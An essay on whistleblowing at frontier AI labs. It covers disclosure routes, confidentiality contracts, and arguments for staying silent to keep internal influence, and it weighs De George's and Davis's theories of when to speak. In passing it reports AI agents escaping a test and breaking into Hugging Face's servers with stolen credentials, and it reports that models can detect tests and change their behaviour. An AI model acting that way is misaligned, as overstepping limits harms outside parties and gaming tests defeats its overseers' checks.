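# Whistleblowing at AI labs, and why worried employees stay silent to keep their influence

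## What AI lab staff can disclose, and to whom

Frontier labs, the best known of which are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their employees often learn of a danger before regulators, customers or the press do, and a few attend the meetings where managers decide whether to release a model. An employee in those meetings who believes the next model is dangerous can argue against its release and, if they lose, try again with the model after that. They can also tell the public, but then they expect to lose their place in the meetings. The choice is hard because the job that gives them something to disclose also gives them inside influence, meaning the power to change company decisions through their position, their access and the trust of leaders.

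In November 2026, Axios interviewed more than 20 people familiar with internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. NV's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026) reports that staff at both companies fear unreleased models are becoming too powerful to use safely. Some experts think the labs should pause the training of new models for now, while others are confident that people can keep control. The interviewees took their worries to a reporter, which is one of several routes.

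### What counts as whistleblowing

Researchers most often use the definition in *Organizational Dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985), which describes a whistleblower as a current or former member of an organisation who discloses "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under the employer's control to someone who may be able to do something about them. A lawful practice can therefore qualify if it is immoral or illegitimate. The recipient can be a journalist or a board member, but not a friend with no power to act.

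Some earlier scholars reserved the word "whistleblowing" for complaints made outside the organisation. Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting*, a guide to research on business ethics, likewise separates "internal reporting" from external whistleblowing, and adds that the great majority of employees tell someone inside. Near and Miceli count both internal and external complaints as whistleblowing, partly because bypassing an immediate boss already challenges the organisation's chain of authority. Their broader definition suits AI labs, where much of what worried staff do stays inside the company.

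The definition does not cover an employee who merely thinks a legitimate decision was unwise and argues for a better one. OpenAI draws much the same line in its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), where it asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and real debate. If so, the company holds, disagreement alone does not mean that something has gone wrong. This line can be very hard to find at a frontier lab, where two well-informed people can read the same test results and one will see a difficult judgement call while the other sees recklessness. Near and Miceli concede that illegitimacy is in the eye of the beholder.

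Some people, such as internal auditors, have a formal duty to report what they find. A safety researcher at a lab is in a similar position. Telling a manager that a model failed a test is part of the researcher's ordinary work, but taking the result to someone else because the manager did not want to hear it starts to look like whistleblowing.

### The routes, from least to most public

Anyone choosing where to report a concern has to guess whether reporting will work and how it might hurt them. Near and Miceli cite a 1981 survey of US federal employees in which about 80% of respondents put effectiveness among the two things that would matter most in deciding whether to report, while about 40% put protection from retaliation (dismissal, demotion, exclusion or other harm for raising a concern) there. Civil servants are hard to dismiss, so fear of retaliation may matter more at a private company,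 but the ranking fits the employee in the meeting, who worries most about losing the power to change the outcome.

An internal report goes to a manager, a hotline, a safety committee or the board. Under OpenAI's policy, for example, staff can raise a safety concern in the normal course of their work, take it to the Compliance team or use an anonymous hotline. The company says it cannot use the hotline's metadata to identify them. Compliance consults people who know the subject and may pass the concern to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or a board committee. Only people who need to know are told. An employee who reports internally keeps their job and access and can still use every other reporting route, but has no say in what happens next.

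Under OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, when someone alleges misconduct, investigators gather documents, interview people and reach a finding. A safety concern gets no formal investigation. Instead, compliance staff check whether the right decision-makers had enough information. This helps an employee who thinks the leadership has not heard about a problem much more than one who thinks the leadership heard everything and chose badly. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI, a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, called the policy the most comprehensive that any frontier lab had published, but found no way in it to appeal against an outcome.

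A confidential report goes to a regulator, a legislator or another authorised outsider and stays out of public view. OpenAI tells its staff that they are "always free" to make such reports without notifying the company, and it names Congress, the Securities and Exchange Commission and a hotline run by California's attorney general. Employees can tell officials a great deal this way, including trade secrets. The company may learn nothing until an official starts asking questions, and until then the employee's position is safe. But the employee gives up control over timing, because the agency decides whether and when to act.

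Some staff do not know that this route exists. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) quotes one AI employee who knew of no government channel and believed that using one would have breached confidentiality agreements. The quotation comes from an anonymous survey whose full results were still unpublished, so it does not show how many staff share this belief.

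An anonymous leak to the press informs the public, but it also alerts the company that someone has leaked. The journalist decides what to print and how to frame it. The leaker keeps their position until someone identifies them, which may not take long if only a handful of people saw the document. They cannot step forward to correct a mistake or answer a denial, and Near and Miceli note that anonymity may affect how credible a complaint appears. OpenAI lists media leaks as misconduct. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* (2025), written by a journalist with long experience of such sources, people usually turn to the press as a last resort, after raising the matter informally and then trying an official channel. But another of the employees whom Wilson and colleagues quote thought an anonymous disclosure to journalists might work best for urgent and significant concerns,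 though they would have preferred a structured channel if one had existed.

A joint statement is a public letter signed by many employees, most of whom keep their jobs. It normally contains opinions and demands but no confidential facts, so readers learn that a worry is widespread, but not which model or test result prompted it. Signers keep most of their standing because a company cannot easily punish so many people at once, but they have to accept wording that everyone can agree to. In July 2026, more than a thousand staff of leading AI companies signed such a letter, calling for slower development.

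A letter with fewer signers gives each of them less protection. Thirteen people signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Seven gave their names, and only one of those seven still worked at a frontier lab. The four signers who were then at OpenAI all stayed anonymous.

When a serving employee goes public under their own name, outsiders can judge the employee's expertise and ask further questions, which they cannot do with a leak. The employee also controls their own words and can correct the record. But their influence inside the company then depends on the goodwill of the people they have criticised. OpenAI's promise not to retaliate clearly covers internal reports and reports to outside authorities. Its policy addresses protection for public disclosure only in an appendix for the European Union, where the law protects such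 disclosure in limited circumstances.

A company can no longer threaten to fire an employee who has resigned and stated their reasons. The former employee chooses when to speak and what to say, and can go on speaking for years. But they lose access to internal information on their last day, and what they know goes out of date as the lab trains new models. Any agreements they signed may still bind them.

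People often use several of these routes in turn. Near and Miceli describe whistleblowers who complain internally first and go public when nothing happens. An employee whose internal report fails can still call a regulator or a reporter. Moving in the other direction is much harder, because someone who has denounced the company on television will struggle to become a trusted voice in release meetings again. Cautious employees therefore have a reason to start with the less public routes and to keep postponing the more public ones.

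### Why AI labs are an unusual case

Much of what lab staff fear is dangerous but not clearly illegal. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) give the example of a company that trains a record-breaking model and finds, in a routine internal test, that users who bypass its restrictions can have it plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think anyone could evade, publicly misdescribes the test results and releases the model. If a disaster followed, a prosecutor might be able to bring a successful charge. Until then, Bullock and Arnold think it highly uncertain that the company has broken any law. At the time of writing, they also doubted that an employee fired for telling a government agency would have any legal recourse.

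Staff have sometimes tried to report a danger under a law about something else. Wilson and colleagues describe a complaint that treated OpenAI's alleged failure to keep its public safety commitments as fraud on investors. They observe that, by this logic, employees of a company that had made no such commitments would have nothing to report. California has since partly filled this gap with a law that covers some reports of catastrophic risk from frontier models.

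The second difficulty is that few outsiders can check a claim. Only the company can run an unreleased model, so an outsider cannot examine it the way an inspector can examine a cracked weld. Bullock and Arnold argue that the people who built a model are often the only ones with the knowledge to identify its risks. Even direct access may not settle the matter. Researchers cited by NV report that current models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. However, some outsiders do now get access. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI let two outside research groups examine internal records after its AI agents hacked another company, though the groups called their investigation brief. For most claims, the public still has to decide whether to believe the employee or the company.

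AI lab staff who consider disclosing information can have a lot of money at stake. OpenAI's stock awards average $1.5 million per employee across a staff of about 4,000 (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). At Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, the average holding was set to exceed $40 million (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*). Early employees raise that average. Cameron (2026) estimates in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* that at most 2,800 people passed $10 million, at a company of about 5,300.

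Companies usually hand over shares in instalments, so an employee who loses the job loses the instalments still to come. A damaging disclosure could also lower the value of shares the employee already owns. But wealth can also make reporting easier. Near and Miceli list other sources of financial support among the things that make reporting more likely, and an employee who can sell several million dollars in shares does not need the next pay cheque. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much of the money the employee has already received.

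Most of these people also work under at-will employment, the usual arrangement in the United States. Either side can end the job at any time without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is not illegal. Wilson and colleagues count 44 states with a "public policy exception", which bars employers from firing someone for a disclosure in the public interest. But courts have required the employee to identify a specific statute that somebody violated, so the exception may not protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law. A company's own promise not to retaliate is not enough by itself. AIWI warns that internal policies create enforceable rights only if they say so explicitly and the employment contract does not disclaim them.

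### Leaving, speaking, breaching confidentiality and reporting a crime

People arguing about whistleblowers often treat these four acts as one. The economist Albert Hirschman separated the first two in 1970, calling it "exit" when people leave a failing organisation and "voice" when they stay and object. Near and Miceli class whistleblowing as voice. An employee can stay and speak, as the signers of the July 2026 letter did, or leave silently, which removes a critic from the company without informing the public.

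An employee can say in public that the industry is moving too fast, or that they disagree with a published safety policy, without breaching confidentiality. Sending internal files to a friend at another company is a breach even if nothing becomes public. The distinction between speaking out and breaching confidentiality matters most when someone loses their job. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026. They said publicly that the company had punished them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers, while OpenAI maintained that they had mishandled sensitive information. An outsider who has not seen the evidence cannot tell which account is right.

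Reporting a crime is narrower than any of these. It can be done entirely in private, and it is the act the law protects most readily, but many of the warnings lab staff want to give do not allege a crime.

Two kinds of contract limit what employees and former employees may say. One is a non-disclosure agreement, a promise not to reveal confidential information such as training methods, test results or release plans. Companies ordinarily want one because a competitor could copy what it learned. The agreement becomes a problem when its wording is so broad that it also appears to forbid reporting to a regulator.

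A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise the company, and it can apply even when the criticism rests entirely on public facts. OpenAI's exit paperwork, which became controversial in 2024, combined non-disparagement and non-disclosure terms. A court might refuse to enforce such terms against a genuine whistleblower, but Bullock and Arnold point out that the threat of a lawsuit can discourage people from speaking even if the lawsuit would fail.

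## The case for staying inside and not going public

Contracts explain only part of the silence at frontier labs. Some worried employees are free to speak, or could resign and then speak freely, but believe they do more good by staying in their jobs and keeping quiet. They may still think the danger is serious. Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, much of it writing about how advanced AI could go wrong. In November 2025 he joined Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He added that a wiser world would not let any company, including Anthropic, try to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

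He joined Anthropic because he thought it might be the best way for him to help. He thought the AI industry would be worse without the company, though he was less sure of this than he wanted to be. His decision didn't depend on this, because he thought a person could do good work inside a company that does harm overall.

This argument supports taking the job but leaves open whether to keep quiet once there. The arguments for staying are considerably stronger than the arguments for silence. Carlsmith did not keep quiet. Before joining Anthropic, he agreed with the company that he would need approval only for writing about his own work there. He could publish freely on everything else, as long as he made clear that he spoke for himself.

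### Reasons to keep the job

Decisions are easiest to change before anyone has made them. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he used to picture a large company as an efficient market, where someone would already be adopting any safety measure that made money and nobody would allow one that cost money. He now thinks this is badly wrong. People are busy, senior managers delegate many decisions, and nobody has the job of looking across the whole company for missed chances to make models safer. Many useful measures meet no opposition but happen late or never unless a safety team does the work.

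Nanda's colleague Rohin Shah, who heads the company's work on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks), gave Wiblin a similar account in December 2025. Shah advises people to think of AI companies as apathetic rather than adversarial. A model like Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements, from speed to the number of languages it speaks, and a change that improves safety can upset any of them, so the company manages only a few safety changes at a time. Someone who can show exactly what to change, and why nothing else will break, has a good chance of getting it done. Shah thinks company safety teams are probably the biggest technical force making AI systems safe. He runs one of those teams, so he is not a neutral judge, but his explanation of why outsiders struggle is specific and plausible.

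Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, imagines a careless AI lab where only ten employees take seriously the risk of misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its makers never intended. Buck Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, an outside group that studies how to limit the harm such a model could do. The ten have little political capital, and the company will undo anything that slows other people down, so their measures must use few resources and require almost nothing of colleagues. Even so, he thinks that with around 3% of the company's computing power they could gather evidence of danger, add safeguards and substantially reduce the risk.

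Shah was more doubtful in the comments. He wrote that almost every useful measure disturbs someone else's work, and that ten typical safety researchers, rather than ten carefully chosen ones, would probably not accomplish much. He expected them to get about 0.3% of the computing power, a tenth of Shlegeris's figure, though he thought that was enough for some useful work.

This argument holds only if the employee's work bears on decisions that are still open and the changes they want are cheap for the company. Carlsmith says he is wary of any hope that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing at serious commercial cost. Many small improvements are cheap, but delaying a major release or dropping out of the race is expensive, and those are the decisions that worry people most.

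A more practical reason to stay is access to the lab's models and computers. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in 2024) lists stronger models, more computing power, better information and stronger collaborators among the advantages of doing safety research inside a lab. Nanda gives the example of a monitor that shuts a model off when a user seems to be planning a cybercrime. The company can use it only if it rarely triggers during ordinary conversations. Academic papers often do not check this, but insiders know to. They also know which tests their colleagues care about, including some that are not public.

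The argument for staying to do research holds only when the research needs unreleased models or knowledge of the company's systems, and plenty of research needs neither. When Wiblin asked Shah which outside work had been most useful to Google DeepMind, Shah named Redwood's research on controlling untrustworthy models. An employee whose project would go just as well at a non-profit cannot use this argument to justify staying. The argument also depends on the company letting insiders publish or apply what they find.

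Another argument for staying is that the company may replace a worried employee who leaves with someone who worries less. One participant in the discussion of *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* asked critics of lab safety jobs whether they would rather the labs hired "less capable or less worried people" for those roles. Along similar lines, Shlegeris usually tells unhappy safety staff not to leave a company that has very few of them, depending on their skills. He makes an exception for Anthropic, where so many people would try to put sensible safeguards in place that one more makes much less difference.

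The argument assumes that the company will fill the vacancy with someone less careful, and that a less careful person would do the job differently. Its strength also depends on what the job is. 80,000 Hours rejects a related excuse for taking a harmful job, that another applicant would have done it anyway. It replies that a company usually offers the job to the person it expects to do it best, so whoever accepts probably does the harmful work better than the runner-up would have. The same reasoning favors staying for a safety researcher, whose replacement would probably do the safety work less well, but it favors leaving for someone who makes models more powerful. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, so from his point of view a slower successor would be no loss.

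An Anthropic researcher who works on making models more capable wrote in 2025 that he thought his job did more good than harm because it gave Anthropic, in particular, more influence. He saw speeding up AI as a downside, and said he would probably quit if large numbers of people at other labs felt as he did. His case depends on Anthropic being more careful than its rivals and staying that way. 80,000 Hours advises readers to avoid such jobs unless they trust the company's leaders and structure enough to feel "awesome" about its effect on the world.

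### Reasons to keep quiet

The arguments so far are not enough to defend silence, because they apply equally to an employee who says in public every week that the race is reckless, provided the company keeps employing and listening to them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has shown that this is at least possible. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that the day after Coxon announced his resignation, Hubinger wrote publicly that Coxon was correct. Hubinger, who did not resign, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

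In *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025), Bagiński and Buteau asked lab employees who would prefer a ban on AGI to the current race to say so openly. They also urged others to be "deeply skeptical" of the motives of people who join labs without speaking out. Nanda declined in a reply to their post. He expected that a public statement from him would either go unnoticed and achieve nothing, or annoy people at the company and reduce his influence there. James Thomson, a former US official, had described the same calculation in 1968 and called it the effectiveness trap.

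Nanda's first concern is trust. He told 80,000 Hours that employees can have a lot of impact if key decision-makers trust and listen to them, and that a good way to earn this is to be a neutral technical adviser who knows the subject. He wants his company's safety team to call out scaremongering so that people listen when the team says something is worrying. He thinks Shah has become very influential at Google DeepMind largely in this way. An adviser who also campaigns in public may start to look ideological.

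This argument holds only if leaders act on the advice of people they trust and stop trusting anyone who speaks publicly. A manager who shares release plans has to be confident that they will not appear in a newspaper, so the argument gives a strong reason not to leak. It gives a reason to hide one's opinions only where leaders resent those opinions, which seems to vary between labs. The Anthropic researcher quoted above wrote that he talked about his views freely in public and that voicing them inside the company did him little social harm, but he did not assume the same was true of other labs. Google DeepMind is part of a much larger company, and Nanda describes it as fairly risk-averse with the media.

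Employees may also want to save their warning for when it will count most. Coxon can resign from Anthropic only once, but an employee who loses an internal argument in March can make it again in June with better test results. Carlsmith applies similar reasoning to Anthropic as a whole. He thinks its warnings about misalignment are unusually credible, so it should use its "crying danger" points wisely. Nanda describes media appearances as a repeated game in which a researcher who causes trouble for the company stops getting permission to give interviews.

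The argument for saving a public warning justifies silence only if warnings lose force with repetition, a better moment comes, and the employee recognises it. Internal objections must also keep their force, which seems doubtful because managers can tire of a colleague who opposes every release, just as readers can tire of a critic. The argument fits a resignation or a major leak much better than an opinion, since Hubinger, for example, can repeat his estimate for as long as Anthropic tolerates it.

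A leak can also hurt people who had nothing to do with it. One commenter under Shlegeris's post listed ways a company might shut out its safety staff. It could stop information passing between teams, avoid hiring people worried about misalignment because it had decided they always cause problems, or, if its leaders feared leaks, move its most advanced project to a small trusted group. A safety team kept unaware of work in these ways could not check it. Nanda expects a milder reaction to public statements. He fears that senior figures will come to see safety researchers in general as "radical troublemakers", and he thought this had already happened to some extent after several waves of departures from OpenAI and its board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive in 2023.

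This argument assumes that leaders blame the whole group for what one member did, and that they would otherwise have kept the group informed. Shah questioned the second assumption, arguing that information flows badly by default in any fast-moving organisation of more than a thousand people, so discretion may not make leaders much more open. Even so, this seems the best argument against leaking, because the leaker's colleagues suffer the consequences without having had any say. It is a much weaker argument against stating an opinion, which reveals nothing that leaders could restrict access to. It is also a weak argument against reporting confidentially to a regulator, unless the company finds out and reacts in the same way.

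Nanda also doubted that speaking out would achieve much. Famous scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton had already raised the alarm, and he would have been shocked if more than 50 lab employees had publicly called for a shutdown. The letter that more than a thousand AI company staff signed in July 2026 suggests that far more people will speak out than he expected, though it asked for something milder than a shutdown. He suggested instead writing an internal memo and posting the most convincing examples of alarming AI behaviour where many colleagues would see them. Nate Soares, who was arguing the other side, agreed that for a researcher with a low public profile, sincere attempts to change the company's culture were probably even better than public statements. But a memo reaches only colleagues, and if the solution is a law, legislators have to hear about the problem too.

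Sometimes an employee is silent because they disagree with the critics. Nanda thought a ban on AGI was politically unrealistic and that governments would probably implement it badly. He asked readers to "remember that disagreement is also a plausible hypothesis" before "concluding corruption". That is fair, but disagreement explains only why he would not sign a call for a ban, not why an employee would hide a worry they do have.

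He acknowledged that people who hear a lab researcher in an interview may assume the researcher is being completely frank and draw the wrong conclusions, but he thought the tradeoff was worth it. Carlsmith similarly worried that his joining Anthropic would make people trust the company more than they should, and he wrote his essay partly to prevent this. Many of the good things Carlsmith hopes a lab will do involve sharing information with people outside it, for example by publishing demonstrations of frightening model behaviour or informing the public about the state of the technology, so one of the main benefits of having concerned people inside is lost if they all keep quiet.

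### The objection that the argument is convenient

All of these arguments give well-paid people reasons to keep their jobs, and several give them reasons not to upset their employers. A reader of Carlsmith's essay asked how someone in his position could accept Anthropic shares, when he might have to conclude that further training was unsafe and lose a great deal of money as a result. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real but planned to take the shares anyway, at least at first, and said he might give them up later. He said he could donate much of the money, but acknowledged that he also valued security, freedom and being able to help his family.

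Another Anthropic employee wrote in the same discussion that the value of their shares hardly affected their decisions, and that they could not remember ever thinking about it when arguing for something commercially costly. A reader pointed out that people do not notice everything that influences them. The employee agreed, but said other pressures on their judgement were much stronger, such as their social circle, a stable high-status job and the feeling of being in the know. If that is right, giving up the shares would not solve the problem. 80,000 Hours advises lab staff to keep friends outside the company and to make sure they could afford to quit. Some people do give up the money; Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity to leave.

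The usual reply is that a convenient argument may still be sound, and this is a good reply for some of the arguments. An outsider with no shares can judge whether a research project needs an unreleased model, or whether a company has so few safety staff that losing one would matter. Shlegeris, who works outside the labs, makes the case for his ten insiders. 80,000 Hours is also outside the labs, although it discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president.

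The reply works less well for claims that only the employee can assess. The case for silence rests on one of these, the belief that leaders listen to this particular person and would stop if they spoke out. Often nobody else can observe that influence, and the employee's money, friendships and self-respect may depend on how they judge it. One safeguard is to say in advance what would change their mind. Carlsmith did this in part when he wrote that he would see it as a strong reason to leave if working at Anthropic kept him from the public writing he wanted to do. He also thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, but he did not say how anyone would recognize it.

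## The case for warning the public

In 2024, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed the public letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He was the only named signer working at a frontier lab at the time. Its signers asked AI companies to let staff talk about danger, and did not call for a ban or a slowdown. In 2025, Nanda expected that a public statement would achieve little and might reduce his influence at the company. The two positions are compatible, because someone can want the freedom to speak without planning to use it.

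### The Right to Warn letter

The letter came out on 4 June 2024. Eleven of its thirteen signers were current or former OpenAI employees, by TIME's count, and the other two had ties to Google DeepMind. The eminent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it.

The signers argued that AI companies have a great deal of private information about what their models can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are. They thought companies had only weak obligations to share some of this with governments, and none to share it with civil society. They also thought companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that specially designed forms of corporate governance would not change this. That left current and former employees "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". But confidentiality agreements stopped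 those people from raising concerns with anyone except the company, which might itself be failing to deal with them.

The signers limited this claim to a world without effective government oversight. Better oversight would weaken it, though probably not by much. Bullock and Arnold point out that insiders remain a valuable source of information even in securities trading, which regulators understand well and supervise closely.

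The first of the letter's four requests was that companies stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risk, and stop punishing critics by interfering with money they have already earned. OpenAI had been pressing departing staff to sign such a contract or lose their vested shares, and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the letter's signers, had refused. Two labs have largely met this request. AIWI reports that OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms and released former employees from them, except where the promise was mutual. Anthropic removed the terms from its standard agreements and said it would not enforce old ones against employees who raise safety concerns. The letter was only partly responsible for these changes, because press coverage had already forced OpenAI to apologise in May 2024. Bullock and Arnold observe that OpenAI's promise did not change the law that had allowed the company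 to propose the terms.

The second request was for a "verifiably anonymous" way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. "Verifiably" is a high standard, because it means employees should be able to check that the company can't identify them. Companies have partly met this request. OpenAI has an anonymous hotline, and in October 2024 it became the first frontier lab to publish its whistleblowing policy. In the survey for Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Anthropic said it had a policy but that it was not public. AIWI notes that Anthropic has released a separate policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's own safety commitments. According to The Information, one company responded to AIWI's campaign for published policies by sending the group a cease-and-desist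 letter.

The independent organisation has proved the hardest part of the second request. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers later fired, said the company had told him it was because of how he communicated with METR. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Even if he and his colleagues did mishandle sensitive information, as OpenAI maintains, an employee who wants to raise a concern with an outside evaluator now has to guess which conversations are safe.

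Third, the signers asked for a culture of open criticism, in which staff could raise concerns with the public, the board and regulators as long as they protected trade secrets. This request covers informal punishment that no contract mentions, so it is hard to tell whether a company has complied. Evan Hubinger kept his job at Anthropic after publicly agreeing with a colleague who had resigned in protest. At OpenAI, the three researchers wrote that the company's statements about their dismissal had chilled a culture of speaking freely and disagreeing openly, which implies that OpenAI used to have one. The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

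The fourth request was the most contentious. The signers wanted companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. In return, they conceded that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should try it first. OpenAI, which treats media leaks as misconduct, has not agreed to this. A company has an obvious reason to refuse, because it would have to let the employee decide when the other processes had failed, and leaders who have heard and rejected a concern will usually think the process worked.

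### When an employee may speak and when they must

The letter sets out what companies should allow. Whether an employee ought to speak out is an older question in business ethics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*, many scholars assume that employees owe their firm some loyalty and so need a justification for taking a concern outside it. Others think employees simply exchange labour for money and owe no loyalty.

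The philosopher Richard De George, who accepted that whistleblowing needs justifying, proposed the best-known test. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces his wording, which concerns engineers and other workers in large corporations who know that a product is unsafe. They are permitted to go public if:

1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
2. they have told their superiors; and
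3. having got no satisfaction there, they have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board.

They have a duty to go public only if two more conditions hold:

4. they have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right and the company is wrong; and
5. there is strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm.

TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* gives a later version with looser conditions. Employees need good reason to believe that disclosure will probably prevent the harm without unreasonable sacrifice. They need to use internal procedures only as far as is reasonable given the danger to others and their own safety, which matters at a lab that may release its next model before the board next meets.

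Michael Davis objected in 1996 that this theory does not fit the people it is meant to describe. Kline (2006), in *On complicity theory*, lists his three paradoxes, which Davis called burden, missing harm and failure. The paradox of burden is that we normally expect people to prevent harm to strangers when doing so requires little sacrifice, but whistleblowers often suffer heavily for speaking up. The paradox of missing harm is that many whistleblowers expose fraud or deceit that was not going to injure anyone. The paradox of failure is that whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm they warn of, so a theory based on prevention would seldom require anyone to speak. Davis's main example was Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who testified to the presidential commission on the Challenger disaster. Most people think he was right to testify, even though the space shuttle had already exploded and its crew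 were dead.

Davis argued instead that the duty comes from complicity. In a passage quoted in Oxford University Press's *Whistleblowing*, he wrote that whistleblowers are "generally deeply involved in the activity they reveal". On his theory, employees must disclose what they know if they believe that their organisation is doing something seriously wrong and that their own work will contribute to it unless they speak. Both beliefs must be justified and true. But employees need not expect disclosure to stop the wrongdoing, because its purpose is to end their own part in it.

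### A researcher who fears a catastrophe but can't prove it

Suppose a researcher who tests models at a frontier lab thinks there is a one-in-ten chance the next model will cause a catastrophe. She tells her manager, the safety committee and finally the board. They listen carefully but disagree. Her evidence is a set of odd test results that competent colleagues interpret differently.

De George would probably permit her to go public. A one-in-ten chance of such large harm seems enough to meet his first condition, though a strict reader might object that the condition mentions harm a product "will" do. She has met the other two conditions, and none of the three requires proof.

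But she has no duty to speak. Her evidence would not convince an impartial observer, and she can't show that publicity would prevent the disaster, since a rival might release a similar model a few months later. Most lab employees with the same fear will be in the same position. There may be no conclusive proof of an unprecedented catastrophe until it happens, and the company controls most of the weaker evidence. De George's test, which was designed for products with known defects, therefore imposes the weakest duty on the employees who fear the greatest harm. His theory also permits an employee to stay silent to keep her influence, if she honestly thinks that this will prevent more harm. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, raises a similar possibility about whistleblowing in general, that speaking out may be admirable but more than morality requires, because whistleblowers risk bullying,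 dismissal and even prison.

Under Davis's account, whether the employee has a duty to speak depends on whether she thinks the company is doing wrong. She may believe that exposing everyone to a one-in-ten chance of disaster without asking them is already a serious wrong. If so, and if her tests help the company release the model, she has to speak, even if the disaster never happens and her warning doesn't work. But she may think the leaders are conscientious people who have made a reasonable mistake about a hard question. Then, however many people might die, she has no duty to speak under Davis's account, because she doesn't believe there is any wrongdoing.

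Davis asks whether the employee is justified in her own belief, rather than whether she could convince an outsider, as De George does. She might be justified by things she has seen but cannot take out of the building. A problem of proof remains, though, because she can't be sure that her belief is true and therefore can't be sure that she has the duty.

The theories also disagree about who has to speak. For De George, a person's job matters only because it affects what they know and can prove. Davis's theory gives the job much more weight because it affects how much the person contributes to the wrong, and an engineer who trains the model contributes far more than a recruiter who hears about the danger. A safety researcher's contribution is harder to judge, because her work may make the model less dangerous but may also give the company the reassuring results it needs to justify a release.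 If she concludes that she is contributing to a wrong, the good she does in meetings does not obviously excuse her silence. Staying quiet to remain influential is therefore much harder to defend under Davis's theory than under De George's.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads Davis's account of whistleblowing as covering only current insiders, so Jeffrey Wigand, who exposed the tobacco company Brown & Williamson after leaving it, would not count as a whistleblower. On that reading, a researcher's duty to blow the whistle would end the day she resigned, even if the model she helped train stayed in use for years. It would be more natural to say that she is still responsible for what she helped build.

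Kline defends the older view, arguing that Davis's paradoxes rest on misunderstandings of it or on misreadings of cases such as Challenger. His main criticism is that complicity cannot explain why governments and the public protect whistleblowers even when a disclosure may damage a company's reputation and lead to job losses. He argues that society protects them to prevent harm and has little interest in keeping an engineer's conscience clear. Kline seems right about why laws protect disclosure, but Davis better explains why an employee with little hope of success might still feel bound to speak.

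### The public's right to know

One democratic argument for warning the public is that people at risk may be entitled to know about a danger even if knowing does not reduce it. Doctors tell patients about incurable illnesses partly because the patients have decisions to make about their own lives. People who learn that a lab is taking a serious risk can likewise decide whether to buy its products, work for it or vote for someone who would regulate it. They can also decide together that the risk is worth taking, rather than have a company decide that for them.

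A lab's risks can fall on outsiders, as they did on Hugging Face. The company had no part in OpenAI's test, but the agents being tested used stolen credentials to enter its servers and look for information they needed for a task. If an OpenAI employee had foreseen this, a warning might have helped Hugging Face protect itself. The democratic argument implies that Hugging Face had a claim to that warning even if it could not have acted on it.

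Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, calls the unauthorised disclosure of classified information "political vigilantism", because the whistleblower oversteps the limits around state secrets to challenge how officials use power. She still thinks it can be justified if the whistleblower acts with suitable restraint and reveals something that the public "ought to know and deliberate about". The case against disclosure looks weaker for an AI lab, because a company can't claim, as an elected government can, that voters gave it the authority to keep some secrets.

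However, the public can have a right to know about a risk without having a right to every document that mentions it. It is also unclear how much the public still has to learn. The Right to Warn signers noted that AI companies had already acknowledged the risks, including human extinction. Another employee who says that AI might kill everyone therefore adds little new information. The case for warning the public is stronger when staff know something specific that the company has not disclosed, such as a failed safety test or a broken public commitment, but these are the facts that companies most often treat as confidential.

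### Objections

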